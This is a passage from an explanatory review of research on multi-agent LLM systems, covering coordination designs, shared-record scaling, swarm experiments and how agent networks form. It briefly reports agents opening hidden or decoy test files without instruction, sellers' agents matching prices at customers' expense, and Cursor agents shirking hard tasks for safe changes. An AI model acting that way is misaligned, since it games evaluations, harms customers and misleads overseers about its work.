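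The reading load grows even in small groups. Mao and colleagues report that reading the record takes up to 4% of each task's cost with Opus and up to 18% with Astra. Multiplying each reported share by the total cost shows that spending on reading rises by a factor of 3.2 to 3.6 when the group grows from two agents to four. If twice as many agents each read twice as much, it would rise fourfold. Four agents also scored lower than two in three of the four combinations. According to Mao and colleagues, each agent in the larger group builds less of its own solution, so one faulty part can end up in several submissions.

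DeLM also worked on pandoc, with Opus 5.5 and a two-hour limit. One Claude Code agent passed 30.1% of the tests, two DeLM agents 38.3%, and four 50.0%. Those four agents nearly matched Agensh's 128, which had six hours. This shows that such a score does not require a hundred agents, but not that DeLM coordinates better, because the models and the underlying software differ.

### A flat group that failed

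The software company Cursor tried giving its agents equal status but abandoned the approach, as Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The agents coordinated through one shared file, where each claimed a task and updated its status. A lock prevented two agents from changing the file at once, but agents held it for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then replaced the lock with a check that rejected any change based on an outdated copy of the file. This worked more reliably, but agents began to avoid responsibility for difficult tasks and make small, safe changes instead.

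Cursor switched to planners, which create tasks, and workers, which only carry them out. Hundreds of workers could then work on one project for weeks. Lin gives no scores for the two designs on the same task, and the models were older, so his account doesn't establish whether agents of equal status or planners do better. Agensh avoids the lock by treating claims as announcements, and its logs show workers taking on integration work that Cursor's equal-status agents might have left undone. Cursor also tried appointing an integrator, but found that it caused more bottlenecks than it solved. In Agensh, several workers took that role and the others chose among them.

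Planners do not prevent every collision. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares two of Cursor's planner-and-worker systems as they rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. With one of the models, the older system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, and 1,173 agents edited a single file. The newer system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. It blocks changes to oversized files until an outside agent splits them, and another agent that took no part in the work resolves conflicts. The newer system's runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565, depending on the models.

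### Putting a limit on reading

Cursor's newer system also includes a shared guide that agents write for each other. Every agent receives the guide's index at the start, and the agents have to keep it within a fixed number of lines. The amount each agent reads therefore doesn't grow as more agents contribute, but they have to decide what to leave out.

ScaleMAS limits each read instead. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, store every finding in a permanent collection and let agents cite the earlier findings that they build on. An agent that searches the collection gets at most k results, ranked by

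score = s + relevance/(highest relevance found)

where relevance measures how well the words match the search, and s is a weight that rises whenever another finding cites this one and otherwise decays. A new finding starts at s = 0. If each citation closes 30% of the gap to 1, which is an invented figure, two citations in quick succession raise s to 0.30 and then to 0.51. An agent's reading now depends on how often it searches and not on how much the group has written.

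Qi and colleagues compared ScaleMAS with all-to-all debate, AOrchestra and DeLM, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B. On BrowseComp-Plus, eight ScaleMAS agents answered 60.0% of the questions, while 16 DeLM agents using about the same number of tokens answered 26.0%. Qi and colleagues also designed a task in which agents search large sets of documentation for contradictions. ScaleMAS improved with every doubling of the number of agents and found 50.9% of the contradictions with 128 agents, whereas DeLM and debate never found more than 7%. The comparison probably used an earlier version of DeLM, and DeLM's poor results with a small model do not contradict its strong results with two frontier models.

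With four agents on BrowseComp-Plus, ScaleMAS scored 55.1%. The score was 46.8% when agents could read only their own findings, and 38.0% for independent agents with no collection. About half of the gain over independent agents therefore came from reading each other's work, and the rest from each agent keeping organised notes. With eight agents, removing the ranking by citations lowered the score from 60.0% to 40.8%.

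Limiting reading does not make every task scale. On a set of algebra proofs, ScaleMAS levelled off just below 60% at about 16 agents and stayed there up to 128. ScaleMAS also limits how much an agent reads per search, but not how many searches it runs. In a harder version of the contradiction task, run with Claude Sonnet 5, an agent working alone searched the collection 12 times, while each agent in a group of eight searched it 65 times.

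### AgentCue: a summary of who has worked with whom

In a large group, a worker needs to find the right partner as well as the right information. An Agensh worker that wants a reviewer has to search the candidates' records, and many workers repeat the same search. AgentCue runs on a modified Agensh and replaces much of this searching with one calculation for the whole group.

Zhu and colleagues count two things: how often each pair of workers has used or reviewed one another's results, and how often each worker has done each type of task. They then fit a latent space model, which gives every worker and every task type a position on a kind of map. For workers i and l, the expected number of collaborations θ_il satisfies

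log θ_il = α_i + α_l + z_i · z_l

Here α_i and α_l measure how active each worker is overall, and z_i and z_l are their positions. The product of the positions is large if the two collaborate more than their activity would predict, and negative if they collaborate less. A similar formula with the same worker positions covers task types:

log θ_ik = β_i + γ_k + z_i · w_k

where β_i is the worker's activity, γ_k the popularity of task type k, and w_k its position.

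In an invented example, worker A has α = 0.2 and position (1.0, 0.5) and needs a partner. Worker B is very active but usually works with others. Worker C is less active but often works with A.

| Candidate | α | Position | Product with A's position | log θ | Expected collaborations θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3 | 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.8 | 2.2 |
| C | 0.3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.6 | 5.0 |

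Ranked by activity alone, B would come first, with 3.0 expected collaborations against 1.6 for C, but accounting for their positions puts C ahead. A then checks the board only to see whether C is free and has the right experience. In one real run, the best-ranked reviewer was busy, so the worker invited another candidate.

AgentCue recalculates the summary after every 32 sessions, where a session is one activation of a worker. The tests used 32 workers running GPT-5.6 Sol, with five runs per benchmark. Each run began with 64 sessions without a summary, then split into three versions that continued from the same point. The first version had only its board and conversation history, the second also had the summary, and the third added advice on how to use the summary and extra checks when reviewing.

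| Benchmark | History only | With summary | With summary and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2: 125 questions across several documents | 57.1% | 57.4% | 59.5% |
| FATE-H: 100 algebra theorems to prove | 78.2% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSWE10: ten programming tasks | 56% | 70% | 70% |

The 14-point gain on DeepSWE10 amounts to 1.4 tasks out of ten, and the standard deviations between runs were 10 to 17 points. On the other two benchmarks, the summary alone added less than half a point. Nearly all of the gain there came with the added advice and review checks, which Zhu and colleagues did not test separately.

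The summary did not clearly reduce reading either. On FATE-H, workers with only the summary read 5.3 published results per session, against 4.7 without it and 4.4 with both the summary and the added advice. On LongBench, the group with both made half as many requests to the board for each wrong answer it corrected, but it corrected more answers, so its total number of requests was slightly higher.

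Zhu and colleagues did not test a coordinator, a fixed graph or a single agent. As a rough comparison, in Mao and colleagues' tests, DeLM running the older GPT-5.4 correctly answered 58% of the same LongBench questions, with every question weighted equally, and GPT-5.4 alone answered 53%. The experiments also used too few workers to test the problem AgentCue is meant to solve.

### A summary that shapes what it measures

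A record of past choices can influence future ones. Suppose that a worker's own preference would lead it to review 60% of the time and write code 40% of the time. If it also takes its past record into account, it will choose reviewing more often, which the next summary will record. Zhu and colleagues model this with a reliance ω, where 0 means that the worker ignores the summary. If p is the share of time spent on a task type and u the worker's own preference for it, the shares settle where

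p ∝ p^ω e^u, so log p = u/(1 − ω) + constant

With ω = 0.5, every difference in preference doubles, and the worker reviews 69% of the time. From ω = 1 upwards, the worker tends to settle on one kind of task, and above 1 this may be the wrong one. In a simulation with ω = 2, 4 of 30 runs headed towards the task type that suited the worker less. Real workers may avoid this because popular types of work run out. In one LongBench run, every worker contributed to at least three of the four task types, but the experiments did not measure ω.

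AgentCue's summary comes from one central program that reads every record, fits the model and publishes the result for everyone, much as AgentNet relies on a shared index of capabilities. The program is not a central coordinator, because it assigns no work and workers can overrule it if they give a reason. If it stopped, they could go back to searching the board, whereas a group that loses its coordinator has nobody to hand out work. Several machines could also run the calculation independently, because it uses only records that every worker can see.

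An error in the summary would still reach every worker at the same time. The activity terms have a similar effect even without an error, because a very active worker moves up everyone's list, so many workers may approach the same few partners and turn them into hubs with their own queues. Checking who is free limits this but adds requests to the board.

The summary also grows with the group, though much more slowly than the records. With 1,024 workers, four task types and two coordinates per position, it would contain about 4,100 numbers, while the workers could form 523,776 pairs. Zhu and colleagues plan to test AgentCue at that size.

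## Anthropic's swarms: searching for software flaws and building a game

Agensh's workers all wrote one program, so one worker's mistake could break another's code. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one experiment where this problem was absent and another where it was severe. In the first, agents searched software for security flaws, and an agent that missed a flaw did not harm the other agents' searches. In the second, groups of agents built a computer game. Every agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and access to a forum where the group could coordinate.

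### 266 flaws against 21

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, which asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. Nobody divided up the work. A separate agent, the arbiter, only decided whether each submitted flaw was new and valid. In the comparison group, independent agents each searched a section of code that Anthropic had picked for them. The table shows the results with Claude Mythos Preview.

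| Method | Flaws found | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm, all flaws | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Swarm, flaws in the core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | 4.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

In total, the swarm found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents. But the independent agents were instructed to look in each project's core directories, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were elsewhere. Without those, the swarm found about 1.5 times as many per token, and Anthropic regards the two methods as comparable on that basis.

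Neither comparison is quite fair. The second still counts all 27 million of the swarm's tokens, including those it used outside the core directories. If the swarm used half of them outside, its rate inside would be back at 9.9. However, Anthropic counts "tokens sampled", which normally means the tokens a model writes, so the swarm's total may leave out the tokens used to read the forum. The number of flaws, 21, is also small, and ten more would have nearly closed the gap in the core directories.

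The two searches had 12 flaws in common. That is over half of the 21 that the independent agents found, but only about 9% of the swarm's flaws in the same directories. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but running both gives 275 flaws, compared with 266 from the swarm alone. The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens to add those nine flaws. The swarm found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would have added about 64 with the same number of tokens.

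The small overlap probably means most of the flaws were still undiscovered when the independent agents stopped. If both methods had drawn at random from the flaws in the core directories, the swarm's finding 12 of the independent agents' 21 would suggest that it had found 57% of all the flaws there, and that the total was about 133/0.57 = 233. Both methods tend to find the easier flaws, so the true total is probably higher.

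The experiment doesn't isolate the forum's effect, because the swarm's agents could both talk to each other and search wherever they expected the most flaws, while the independent agents had to stay where Anthropic put them. Separating the two effects would take a third group of 45 agents that could choose their targets but had no forum. That group might do badly, because copies of one model tend to pick the same targets. If so, the forum's main value would be in spreading the agents out.

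Anthropic saw the swarm's agents build their own tools and specialise in particular types of flaw, and predicts that such groups will eventually beat uncoordinated search. It did not measure how much the specialisation contributed. A swarm running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, so the choice of model probably mattered a great deal too, although that total is not adjusted for token use.

### A game built by 10 to 80 agents

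For the second experiment, Anthropic asked groups of agents to create a text-based fantasy game with an open world, playable in a web browser. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tried three prompts:

- The baseline prompt told the agents to form teams and work with each other.
- Another prompt prescribed the types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing.
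- The "CEO hierarchy" prompt made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, which would limit a group however it was organised. Because every group did badly, the experiment can't show that one structure is as good as another. All the agents also kept their access to the forum and the repository, so the agent with the title of chief executive did not control who talked to whom.

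The groups differed much more by model. Anthropic tracked how many pull requests (proposals to add a change to the main version of the code) the groups merged, and how much the agents shared files. If p is the fraction of a file that an agent wrote, its code sharing over all its files is

Σp(1 − p) / Σp

An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another scores (0 + 0.2 × 0.8)/1.2 = 0.13. One that wrote 20% of each of five files scores 0.8.

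| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few in large groups | Agents changed the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Higher than the other models with high merge rates |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, or 11 to 12 per agent, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of merged requests fell steeply as the groups grew from 10 agents to 80.

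Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided these conflicts mostly by working on separate files, with the typical agent writing nearly all of every file it worked on. Two changes conflict when they alter the same lines, so agents that keep to their own files can merge almost everything without reading a teammate's code. That can be good design if the parts are separate, but a game's map, combat and interface have to work together, and a merge rate does not measure whether they do. Lin describes Cursor's equal-status agents staying busy without conflict in a similar way, by preferring small, safe changes to hard problems.

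Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code, though that amount was still low in absolute terms. Its games were no better than the other models', so neither measure is a reliable guide to the quality of the game.

Other tests suggest that agents struggle to share code even in small groups. On *CooperBench*, a set of tasks from real open-source projects, coding agents succeeded 30% less often on average when working together than when working alone. They sent vague and badly timed messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing.

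### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

The agents were copies of one model, with the same training and the same prompt, so they favoured the same name even though many others were available. If each agent picks that name with probability 0.6, two agents both pick it 36% of the time. Thirty agents choosing at random from about 640 equally likely names would have an even chance of avoiding any clash.

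Anthropic gives several other examples:

- In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- Agents in a swarm each had to build something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. They could talk to each other, but the agents with similar projects still ran into similar failures.
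- Agents that shared a job queue of limited capacity flooded it with requests, up to 30 per second from a single program. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

Similarity helps when agents need to match. In a pricing game, sellers with identical costs used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny, even after Anthropic removed every private channel. This helped the sellers at their customers' expense. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, several small open-weight models beat the game-theoretic baseline when two copies had to choose the same action, but did badly when the copies had to choose different ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well at both, so stronger models can overcome the difficulty of choosing different actions, at least in two-player games.

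Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, studied the difficulty with two copies of a model that had to take eight targets within ten steps and could not communicate. In one version, an agent gets a target only if the other agent does not pick it in the same step. If both copies draw their choice from the same probabilities over K targets, they choose different ones with probability at most

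1 − 1/K

With eight targets, the two agents have at most a 7/8 chance of avoiding a clash. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they must also avoid a clash with six, four and two targets left, so their chance of doing so is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 27%. This limit holds for every model and prompt, as long as both agents draw from the same probabilities.

Making the agents different avoids this problem. The table shows how often they took all eight targets in time. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more random.

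| What distinguishes the two agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| The labels A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| The roles Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% |

Randomness helped only slightly, while a label that contains no instructions solved nearly the whole problem. The label works only if the agents reason about it. In these runs, a prompt told them to work out whether each target needed one agent or both, put the targets in an order both would choose, and take the share that matched their label. Without this prompt, agents with the Leader and Follower roles succeeded only 40.7% of the time. Asking each agent to predict its partner's move raised this to 72.7%, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time, because an agent that imagines a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning.

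A larger project ran into the same obstacle. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler without an orchestrator, at a cost of just under $20,000. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository accepted the first claim and the second agent had to choose another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests.

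Then the agents had to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini, the system's human designer, divided the work by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and leaving the rest to the agents' own compiler. Each agent then faced different bugs, and the group made progress again.

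Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run the same model. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common practices, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' prompts and motives. A forum also can't prevent the first clash if all the agents act before any of them has posted.

### Facts that only one agent holds

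A group of agents can also fail because its members know different things. Anthropic tested this by having four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as which property to buy, and then vote. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive evidence for the right one was in facts that only one agent knew.

Suppose all four agents know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favour of B. Together they have four points for B and three for A, but each agent alone sees three for A and one for B. The group will therefore choose A unless the agents share their private points and take each other's seriously.

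Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85% of cases, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models, over 400 trials per model. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, but Anthropic designed the task so that ignoring the private facts leads to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

The models could therefore weigh the evidence, but the groups lost it in discussion. All four agents took part, so a better choice of links between them would not obviously have helped. A coordinator might not have helped either, since it too would depend on the others to report facts that seem to contradict everything else they know.

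Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would also make them easier to mislead. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. Anthropic argues that trust has to depend on the source, and that agents lack the reputations and courts that help people judge whom to trust.

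### What 1,902 coding runs looked like

The game experiment had no clear measure of success, which made it hard to judge the chief executive. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) instead used small Python tasks with fixed tests. All 1,902 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The runs varied in team size (one to eight agents, and up to 16 in a few runs), whether one agent was the coordinator, and whether coordination through shared files was unavailable, optional or required. Any agent could message any other, so the agents determined their own communication graph.

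The agents worked on two kinds of task. In one, each agent held part of a specification for a single function, and the team had to piece it together. In the other, each agent wrote one or more steps of a processing chain. The table shows the average number of partners per agent, where two agents count as partners if one sent the other at least two messages.

| Agents | Partners if everyone talked to everyone | Shared specification | Processing chain |
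|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.92 | 1.57 |
| 8 | 7 | 5.47 | 2.99 |
| 16 | 15 | – | 0.28 |

The task largely determined the shape of each network, though neither had a hub. Agents with a shared specification talked to nearly everyone, while those on a chain mostly needed to agree on formats with their neighbours.

The number of messages grew almost with the square of team size up to eight agents, but much of this growth came from a single round of introductions. On a 16-step chain, teams of eight sent 47.0 messages on average and teams of 16 sent 46.8. Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents eventually requires no extra messages. However, the larger teams sent fewer messages to single agents (12.2, down from 34.6) and more broadcasts to the whole team (34.0, up from 12.3), and each broadcast in a team of 16 has 15 readers. If everyone reads the broadcasts, the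 number of messages read rises from about 121 to 522. The work has moved from writing messages to reading them, as it does on Agensh's shared board.

Extra agents also made work for the others. When four of eight agents each held one part of a four-part specification, the other four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the first four for everything.

Naming a coordinator had no reliable effect. Only the coordinator's own prompt mentioned the role, and messages did not concentrate on that agent. Destefanis and Aste expected a coordinator to help most when two agents held contradictory rules and someone had to choose between them. In their most controlled runs of this kind, with eight agents, flat teams passed in 69 of 91 runs (76%) and teams with a coordinator in 69 of 93 (74%). This fits Anthropic's result with the chief executive prompt, but both experiments tested only the effect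 of a job title. Neither forced messages to go through the coordinator or let it check the others' work before they could merge it.

A leader may be more useful when agents have different interests. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated several users who shared a resource and each had their own agent. When the resource was a budget, combining a designated leader with clearly stated priorities improved the results.

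Making eight agents coordinate through files cut the tokens they wrote by about 42% on the shared-specification task, because one file replaced many messages. On the chain task, where agents already passed their work along in files, the same rule increased the tokens by 10%.

The clearest failure came from splitting the work too finely. Teams of two and four agents each succeeded at an eight-step calculation in nine of ten runs, while teams of eight failed all ten. Step 7's instructions were to pass on unrounded tax, and step 8's were to round everything at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps and could see that the instructions fitted together. In the teams of eight, each agent had one step, and the agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. No agent was responsible for making the two steps fit together, and a safety check that no agent is responsible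 for can be missed in the same way.

In the main runs, the agents could also access the hidden tests, and they opened them in 234 runs without being told to. Destefanis and Aste therefore repeated the most important conditions in 244 runs with decoys in place of the test files. The results for coordinators and shared files held up. Agents opened the decoy test file in 80% of these runs.

Results can also vary when the set-up stays the same. Destefanis and Aste ran all the flat teams twice with identical prompts. On the shared specification, one configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run in one round and 2.0 in the other, while the chain gave nearly the same figures both times. The tasks that left agents the most freedom to organise themselves were the least repeatable. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's search for flaws, which compared one long swarm run with one independent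 run.

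## What networks form when agents choose their own links

Destefanis and Aste's coding teams formed no hubs, but they had at most 16 agents and worked on one short task. A hub takes time to form because its early partners have to attract later ones. Studies in which agents choose partners repeatedly show more of this process. In one, agents propose and accept links in a growing network. In others, agents change their links during a cooperation game, or robots call in other robots for help.

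### How a hub forms without a plan

Preferential attachment is the tendency of new links to go to agents that already have many. In the standard model, a newcomer picks an agent that has k links with a probability proportional to

k^μ

where μ sets the strength of the tendency. At μ = 0 the choice is random.

Suppose that agent A is linked to B, C, D and E, and that B and C are also linked to each other. A sixth agent arrives and picks one partner.

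| Agent | Links | Chance at μ = 0 | Chance at μ = 1 | Chance at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20% | 40% | 62% |
| B | 2 | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| D | 1 | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 10% | 4% |

If the newcomer picks A, the next newcomer will pick A with 69% probability at μ = 2, and A becomes a hub without anyone appointing it.

De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, tested whether language models behave like this. They added GPT-3.5 agents to a network one at a time, and each newcomer picked its partners from a list of random three-character names. They varied whether the list showed link counts and whether they shuffled the names among the agents at every step.

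| Link counts | Names | Resulting network |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Fixed | A handful of agents hold nearly all the links |
| Hidden | Fixed | Unequal, but age does not predict popularity |
| Shown | Shuffled | Unequal in the way of human social networks |
| Hidden | Shuffled | Close to random |

GPT-3.5 tended to choose agents named with certain strings of letters, so a few agents became popular for their names alone. Popularity and names each made the number of links per agent unequal, and together they produced the most extreme hubs. The agents had no task, so competence played no part.

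In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) found that three later models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all favoured well-connected partners more strongly than GPT-3.5 did. The agents also linked to others with the same favourite colour about as readily as to those with the same hobby.

### A network that grows by persuasion

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), each agent held one of five passages needed to answer a question and had to get the rest from the others. In a second version of the task, the agents debated. Every network contained two types of agent, which differed in their model, their role or both.

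A run starts with two agents of each type and no links. At each of 100 steps, a program called the administrator arranges three possible links. Half the time they are between existing agents, and otherwise they involve a newcomer. A run therefore ends with about 54 agents, although the abstract mentions 100. Each possible link goes through the same procedure:

1. The administrator picks a sender and a receiver.
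2. The sender writes a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it.
3. The receiver sees this pitch, the sender's passage, its role and the name of its model, and accepts or rejects the offer.
4. If it accepts, it decides how many tokens, extra rounds and how much reasoning effort to spend on the link. These amounts become the link's weight.

The agents' freedom has a limit, because they don't choose whom to approach. The administrator first picks a type and then a random agent of that type. For a receiver, the probability of picking type R is

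(traffic received by R + δN_R) / (all traffic + δN)

where N_R is the number of R agents, N the number of all agents, and δ = 1.5. After 20 steps the total traffic is 60 units. If there are seven agents of each type and R has received 70% of the traffic, the next receiver is an R agent with probability (42 + 10.5)/(60 + 21) = 65%. Part of the "rich get richer" effect is therefore built into the experiment.

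Zhang and Krishnamurthy report that a few agents have far more links than the rest (a heavy-tailed distribution), unlike in a random graph where every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked. But in a growing network, early agents have more time to collect links. Even if the administrator picked at random, each of the four founders would take part in about 24 offers on average, while an agent that joined at the last step would take part in three. The administrator ignores differences in popularity among agents of the same type, and the published prompts don't show the agents any link counts. The results are therefore better evidence of inequality between types than of individual agents attracting links because they are popular.

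### Strong models and persuasive roles

A glass ceiling is a barrier that keeps capable members of a group out of top positions. To test for one, Zhang and Krishnamurthy define a type's influence as the traffic it sends divided by the traffic it receives. If R agents send 60 units and receive 50 while B agents send 40 and receive 50, their influences are 1.2 and 0.8, a ratio of 0.67 for B against R. There are two tests:

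- An average glass ceiling exists if this ratio stays far below 1 in the long run.
- A tail glass ceiling exists if one type's chance of being among the most influential agents becomes vanishingly small compared with the other's.

The first test has no numerical cut-off, and 100 steps can only suggest what happens in the long run. The measure also does not identify hubs, since an agent that sends two units and receives one has more "influence" than a hub that sends 20 and receives 20.

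When the types differed only in model, the type with the stronger model usually gained more influence. This held for GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a large Llama model against a small one. But receivers could see the name of the sender's model, so they may have been responding to the name, to a better pitch, or to both.

When all agents ran the same model, those in the role of "Explainer" gained more influence than "Verifiers", and "Proponents" more than "Opponents". The advantage usually survived even when the Verifiers and Opponents ran the stronger Gemini model, probably because an agent told to explain writes a better advertisement than one told to check. Receivers also had instructions to consider how persuasive and confident an advertisement was when judging the sender's reliability. Receivers with different instructions, or with a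 record of past results, might choose differently.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the networks and let the agents exchange information for five rounds on 50 questions. Correct answers spread when the central role was the more reliable one, and false claims spread when it was the less reliable one. Weakening the links from the central role to the other role modestly improved answers when the central role was less reliable, but made them worse when it was more reliable. They conclude that strengthening preferential attachment helps when the central agents are reliable, but they only weakened it in this experiment.

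An early lead need not last for ever. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that each type's share of traffic settles at one value, whatever happened at the start, provided that the feedback is weak enough. When the same δ applies to senders and receivers, their condition is

2dm/(d + νδ) < 1

Here d = 3 is the number of quantities on each link, ν = 0.5 is the chance that a step adds an agent, and m is an upper limit on the average weight of a link between any two types. Since each step adds one unit of each quantity, m must be at least 1. The left side is then at least 6/3.75 = 1.6, so the proof does not cover the paper's experiments. The condition is stricter than necessary, and the shares may still settle.

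### What hubs do to the case against coordinators

In the five-agent example, if D crashes, the other four stay connected. If A crashes, B and C stay connected to each other, but D and E are isolated. A is therefore a single point of failure, even though the group has no coordinator. A designer knows which agent is the coordinator and can keep a backup ready, whereas a hub can form unnoticed. However, agents that choose their own links can look for new partners after a crash, if they can still find one another. Zhang and Krishnamurthy did not remove any hubs, so their experiments don't show how well agents recover.

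Hubs can also recreate the bottleneck of a central coordinator. In many networks with hubs, the share of agents with k links is proportional to k^−α, and the largest hub in a group of N has roughly N^(1/(α − 1)) links. The standard model with μ = 1 gives α = 3, so the largest hub among 256 agents has about 16 links and, at 500 tokens per message, reads 8,000 tokens per round. But De Marzo and colleagues measured α at about 1.9 in their network with shown counts and shuffled names. For any α of 2 or less, the formula implies that the largest hub is linked to the whole group and reads as much as a coordinator would.

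A network in which all the other agents depend on one hub is only two levels deep, so the shallow hierarchies that Dochkina measured could still have contained hubs.

The largest natural example is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. It reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups within a week, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found extreme inequality in attention and few links that ran both ways. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) found that the agents that wrote to the most others were critical to keeping the network connected.

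*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found the same inequality in who writes comments, but no agents with lasting authority. Even the accounts with the most comments received only a small share of the total. The two findings are compatible because an agent can connect many others without leading them. Moltbook's agents also share no task, so its hubs show what can form without a coordinator, but not whether such hubs would slow down a team at work.

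### Competence, labels and early luck

A hub does little harm if agents chose it because it is good at the job. *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels alone can attract partners by having Claude Haiku 4.5 choose one of six candidates for a task. The prompt stated that all six had the same model, tools, knowledge and speed, and differed only in personality. In 150 trials, the model picked the "organized, disciplined" candidate 69% of the time, the "curious and imaginative" one 22% and the "vigilant" one 9%, and never picked the other three.

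Agents chose the imaginative candidate for every creative task and the disciplined one for 97% of the planning tasks. Working style may be a reasonable tie-breaker when nothing else differs. But a few words of profile text moved a candidate's share of the choices from 0% to 100%, so in a large group, agents whose profiles contain the right words could become hubs regardless of the quality of their work. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the chosen partners performed better.

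Agents can choose badly even when they see their peers' track records. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. Before each choice, the model saw how often each peer had been right. In a version where one peer was right 60% of the time and the other 40%, the small model Qwen2.5-7B ended up mostly using the worse peer in 50% of runs.

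Early luck can explain much of this. Suppose the model tries each peer once, keeps whichever was right, and picks at random if they tie. Only B is right in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, and they tie in 48%, so the model settles on B in 16 + 24 = 40% of cases. Qwen did no better than chance, even though it had 50 rounds to switch peers.

The standard remedy is to add a bonus to the scores of peers that have rarely been chosen. Giving Qwen the formula reduced the rate at which it settled on the worse peer to 23%. When a calculator computed the scores and Qwen only had to read them, the rate fell to zero. AgentNet strengthens links after a success without such a bonus, so this kind of rule could preserve an early lucky choice.

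Larger models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5 also tended to commit to one peer early, though GPT-5 explored somewhat more. On graduate-level science questions in a team with three small models, GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been the best of the three, but GPT-5 had barely tried the others. In a different test, ten agents each held one passage of a document set, and the useful passages moved to new agents with each question. Choosing partners at random worked better there than letting the agents choose.

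### Eight agents that can drop a partner

Choosing partners could also protect a group if agents dropped those that contribute nothing. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player gains more by keeping its money. Eight agents began with $1 each and played 16 rounds. A cooperating agent paid $0.05 per neighbour, and each neighbour received $0.10. A defecting agent paid nothing and still collected from its cooperating neighbours.

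After each round, a program picked either one of an agent's neighbours or one agent that it had no link to. The agent saw what that player had just done and decided whether to keep or drop the link, or whether to add one. The agents ran Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-3, two agents per model in the mixed groups. There were three starting networks:

- a small-world network, which is a ring of neighbours with some links moved at random
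- a network grown by preferential attachment
- a random network, in which each possible link exists with probability 0.3

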